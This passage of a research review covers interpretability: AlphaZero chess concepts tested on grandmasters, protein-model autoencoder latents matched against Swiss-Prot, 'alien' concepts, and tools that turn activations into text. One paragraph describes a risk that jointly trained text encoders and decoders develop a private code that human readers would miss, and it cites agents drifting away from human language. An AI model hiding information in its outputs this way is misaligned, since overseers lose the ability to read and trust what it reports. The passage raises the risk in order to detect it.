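$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

Here the $u_i$ are the directions, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights that fit $v$ best. If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the main human direction is $(1, 0)$ and AlphaZero's is $(0, 1)$, then the errors are 0.64 and 0.36, and the novelty score is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

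The score is biased towards novelty because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also depends on which positions occur in the games rather than on what the players understood. A grandmaster could know an idea well but seldom reach a position where it applies.

### Four grandmasters before and after instruction

The test on people avoids some of these problems. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. The players solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged to the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

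| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, or an average of 0.85 per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but with these counts and this total it must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the published standard error implies.

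The study also lacked a comparison group for the human players, although it had one for the student networks. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may simply have learned to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. Ruling this out would require some players to study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

One puzzle illustrates the kind of novelty involved. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move, then retreats it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

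Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and when to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues describe combining the two as new, but admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The results are better evidence that AlphaZero combines known ideas in unfamiliar ways than that it has a basic concept chess players lacked.

### New to people but present in the data

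Even a chess concept new to people would have appeared in AlphaZero's training data, which consisted of its own games. If AlphaZero regularly plays a certain kind of sacrifice, its games contain many examples, and an analyst could in principle work out the idea from them.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network, even though it had never seen a human game. AlphaZero learned both the familiar concepts and the unfamiliar ones from self-play, so whether people know a concept doesn't determine whether the training data contain it.

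Self-play also changes the training data as the network learns. The search finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone, that move becomes part of the game record, and later training teaches the network to prefer it. A concept could therefore be missing from the early games and common in the later ones, and the search may have found it before the network represented it.

### Protein latents and an incomplete database

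Proteins are chains of amino acids. The protein language model ESM-2 learned to predict hidden amino acids, about 15% of each sequence, from the rest. Its training sequences came without notes on what any part of the protein does. Curators record that information in a separate database, Swiss-Prot, so every match between a latent and a Swiss-Prot entry involves a concept that is not named in the training data.

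In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained dictionaries of about 10,000 latents on each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model and compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. They counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both the proteins used for the search and new ones. In a single layer, up to 2,548 latents matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 15 for the model's own neurons.

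Simon and Zou's scoring rule allows for latents that are narrower than the annotations by counting a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it. For example, one latent is active at just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but it covered only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, which would give an F1 of 0.02. Counting by domain instead raised its recall to 1.

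With the model's weights shuffled, no latents matched a biological concept, although hundreds still tracked particular amino acids. This is a clearer difference than researchers have found between trained and random language models. Binding sites, like forks in chess, depend on combinations of inputs.

Coverage also depends on the size of the protein model. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), dictionaries of 20,480 latents covered 15–20% of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts for an ESM-2 model with 8 million parameters and 49% for one with 3 billion. The dictionaries also had the same number of active latents, so the larger model probably represents more of these concepts in a form that an autoencoder can find.

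Most latents matched no listed concept. Fewer than 20% of the latents across the layers of Simon and Zou's model matched a Swiss-Prot concept. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to fold proteins and reason about their function, used a far longer list of 562 concepts for parts of proteins and 8,714 for whole proteins. The paper matched 13.7% of the model's latents to a concept, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary.

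### What the unmatched latents turned out to be

A latent that matches nothing in a database may represent new biology, or the database may be incomplete. Suppose a latent detects a type of binding site with a precision and recall of 0.7, but curators have recorded only a random half of these sites. Its measured precision would be 0.35 and its F1 would fall from 0.7 to 0.47, so it would fail the test and appear to represent something unknown. *RumiFold* treats its scores as lower bounds for this reason. Some databases are also very small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and other complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because each one takes slow laboratory work to find.

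Simon and Zou found a group of latents that had no Swiss-Prot match but were active on glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists know these enzymes well, so the latents were new only relative to the Swiss-Prot list. They also report that latents can fill in annotations missing from protein databases. If a latent reliably marks a known site in annotated proteins and is also active in a protein without the annotation, a biologist can check whether the site is there.

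A language model wrote descriptions of latents outside the list, based on 40 proteins on which each latent's activity varied. The researchers then tested the descriptions of 1,200 latents by using them to predict how active each latent would be on various proteins. An accurate prediction shows that the description fits, but also that existing words can describe the pattern.

Confirming patterns that biologists may not know requires experiments. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied a model that predicts how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some latents associated with high stability were active on amino acids already known to affect it. Others were active on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability, which the study calls candidates. To confirm them, researchers would have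 to change those amino acids and measure the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) instead labels latents by geometry, which can be calculated without waiting for a curator. ESM-2's training data contain no shapes, yet researchers can recover from its activations which amino acids touch in the folded protein. This information can also be recovered from the sequences, because when two amino acids touch, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store such paired changes rather than the physics of folding.

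### Alien concepts and xeno-representations

An expert can in principle learn a new chess idea or binding pattern, but some philosophers and researchers ask whether models could also have concepts that no person could learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the set of a machine's concepts, $C_M$, with the set of human concepts, $C_H$. Concepts in $C_M$ but not $C_H$ are new to people, though people may come to understand them through teaching or translation. Among these, alien concepts are those that affect the model's behaviour and that people effectively cannot translate.

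By this definition, the AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters learned are not alien. Four puzzles before and four after are too few to tell whether the five concepts on which they didn't improve are alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, given enough time and good tools. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". They don't argue that either version is true, only that research on the inner workings of models depends on the weaker one, because it could not succeed if most of what matters were beyond human understanding.

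In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that a model represents and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call "xeno-representations". They argue formally that if a model's activations can take infinitely many values, some ways of dividing those values into two groups have no description. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions could be put in a numbered list, but there are too many such divisions for any numbered list.

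This argument also applies to a thermometer. A temperature between 0 and 1 degrees can take infinitely many values, and most ways of dividing them have no description, but nobody concludes that thermometers have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most divisions are arbitrary and that real networks have finitely many states. The argument therefore does not settle whether any trained model uses even one distinction that people could not understand, which they call an empirical question.

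To answer it, they propose looking for an internal structure that meets three conditions:

- Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it has specific effects on the model's computation or behaviour, beyond those of changing a random direction by the same amount.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself is stable.

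The first two conditions are good tests of whether a feature is real, especially if researchers choose the feature on one set of data and measure its effects on another. The third tests the describer as much as the feature. When an autoencoder spreads a familiar concept over many latents, as with word order in GPT-2 small, any one of those latents could be stable, affect the output and be hard to describe.

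Researchers can also fail to describe a feature because they are using the wrong terms, as they did with modular multiplication before they looked at the exponents. A feature that meets all three conditions today could therefore stop counting as alien later, and no number of failed descriptions could prove that a successful one is impossible.

Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples of xeno-representations but have not found a real one. One example is a structure that pulls the activations for unrelated texts towards the same region for no reason anyone can name. Another is a point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This point exists in any activation space, but they count it as a representation only if the model uses it.

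### The search for familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the methods for finding features favour familiar concepts, so the familiar names of most published features may not show that unfamiliar ones are rare. Probes depend on labels from people, and researchers usually judge an autoencoder's latents by whether someone can describe them in words.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model has 700 familiar features and 300 unfamiliar ones. If a method gives acceptable descriptions to 80% of the familiar features and, by mistake, to 5% of the unfamiliar ones, researchers will report 575 features, all with familiar names, and 560 of those names will be right. Researchers could not tell from the list that 30% of the model's features were unfamiliar.

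Protein models illustrate how much the labelling method matters. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary in which GPT-5 agents gave each of the 16,384 latents a detailed biological description. Eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, account for 16,113 of them, so at most 271 could have been marked as unknown if each latent has only one category. *RumiFold* trained dictionaries of the same size on the same family of protein models, and only 21.3% of their latents passed its test against database annotations. The layers and models may differ, and missing annotations lower RumiFold's figure. Still, a description for every latent does not mean that every latent tracks a known concept.

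Researchers who use autoencoders also make assumptions before anyone labels a latent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using an autoencoder means assuming that features are sparse and linear, and that designs that keep only the largest values add the assumption that small values rarely matter. An unfamiliar feature that broke these assumptions would not appear in the dictionary.

Because of this bias, a list of well-described latents cannot be used to estimate how many unfamiliar ones there are. The bias does not show that unfamiliar features exist, however. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so even an unbiased search would probably find many familiar concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues agree. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more neutral starting point. They treat the set of inputs that activates a latent as a concept in its own right, so a latent that seems to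 mix several concepts does so only relative to human vocabulary. Researchers could then report how much of that set each human concept covers, and leave the rest unnamed.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Newer tools turn activations into text without a dictionary of latents. Pierucci and colleagues describe two of them. One, the Jacobian Lens, identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. It can find a concept only through the words that the concept promotes, so it is also biased towards concepts that people can name.

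A Natural Language Autoencoder writes a description of an activation and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Its advantage over ordinary labelling is that the reconstruction error measures how much the description leaves out. If the description captured only familiar concepts and the model relied heavily on others, the reconstruction should be poor.

Poor reconstruction also has simpler causes. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 1,560 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers stored with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Much of what the description omits could be noise or detail about familiar things.

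Good reconstruction can also be misleading. If the part that writes the text and the part that reads it are trained together, they could develop a private code, in which an odd choice of adjective carries information that no human reader would notice. Pierucci and colleagues cite a related result in which agents that had learned human language drifted away from it when researchers trained them only to succeed at a shared task. Researchers could check for this by paraphrasing each description before rebuilding the activation. If the error rises sharply, the original wording was carrying information beyond its meaning.

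Researchers could also subtract the reconstruction from the activation and study the remainder. A stable direction in the remainder with specific effects on behaviour would be a good candidate for an unfamiliar concept. These tools could not name that direction, but they would help isolate it by removing what people can already describe.

### Training without the concept

The most direct way to test whether a model can form a concept missing from its training data is to remove the concept from the data. Researchers would train one model on a corpus with all text about the concept removed, and another on the same corpus with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. They would then show both models new text containing the concept and compare their activations, with a random network as a further control.

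Researchers could instead remove a whole period of history from the training data. For example, a corpus that ended in 1860 would describe the properties of many chemical elements but not Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869. Researchers could then test whether a model trained on that corpus arranges the elements in a repeating pattern. This would be a better choice than penicillin because the evidence for the pattern was largely in print before the table appeared. However, some chemists had already grouped similar elements in threes, so the corpus would contain part of the answer.

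The choice of method matters as well as the choice of concept. An autoencoder trained on text that includes a concept missing from the model's training data may learn its own latent for that concept, as in the thought experiment about Wikipedia. An autoencoder trained on the reduced corpus, where the concept never appears, is unlikely to learn one. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept.

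A probe can detect a concept that was absent from a model's training data, because the model can represent something new by combining concepts it has learned. Pierucci and colleagues note that people understand a mermaid as part woman and part fish. A model that had never read about mermaids could activate features for both, and a probe would then detect mermaids easily. Researchers could subtract the directions for woman and fish, then test whether anything specific to mermaids remained and whether the model used it.

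Existing experiments have withheld only part of the evidence for a concept. Li and colleagues trained an Othello model on games that left out one of the opening moves, but it could still learn the same rules and the same kind of board from the remaining games. Karkada and colleagues erased the statistics for pairs of months, but the statistics linking months to other words were still enough to arrange the months in a circle. Deleting the obvious mentions of a concept may therefore leave most of the evidence for it in place.

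AlphaZero is the most thorough case because its training included no human games. It still formed many of the concepts that chess players use, which suggests that these concepts come from the game and the aim of winning rather than from how people describe chess. A language model has only its text to learn concepts from, so this result may not apply to it.

### Withholding a class from the autoencoder alone

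Researchers can use much less compute by leaving a concept out of the autoencoder's training data only, but this would only test whether the autoencoder can describe activations of a kind missing from its training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train autoencoders on the outputs of DINOv3, an image network, for ten classes of photographs that include churches, garbage trucks and parachutes. If they left out the parachutes, DINOv3 could still have a feature for them, because the huge collection of images it learned from probably included parachutes.

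Their theory suggests caution even about that. A latent with a ReLU function is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. That side may contain every truck in the training data and no other class, but also large empty regions where an unseen class could fall. For instance, a latent might be active on every truck and on nothing else in the nine remaining classes, and all the parachutes might fall on the same side of the boundary. With equal numbers of trucks and parachutes, this latent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for parachutes. Its F1 of 0.67 would pass the threshold that Simon and Zou used for proteins, even though the autoencoder learned the latent from trucks.
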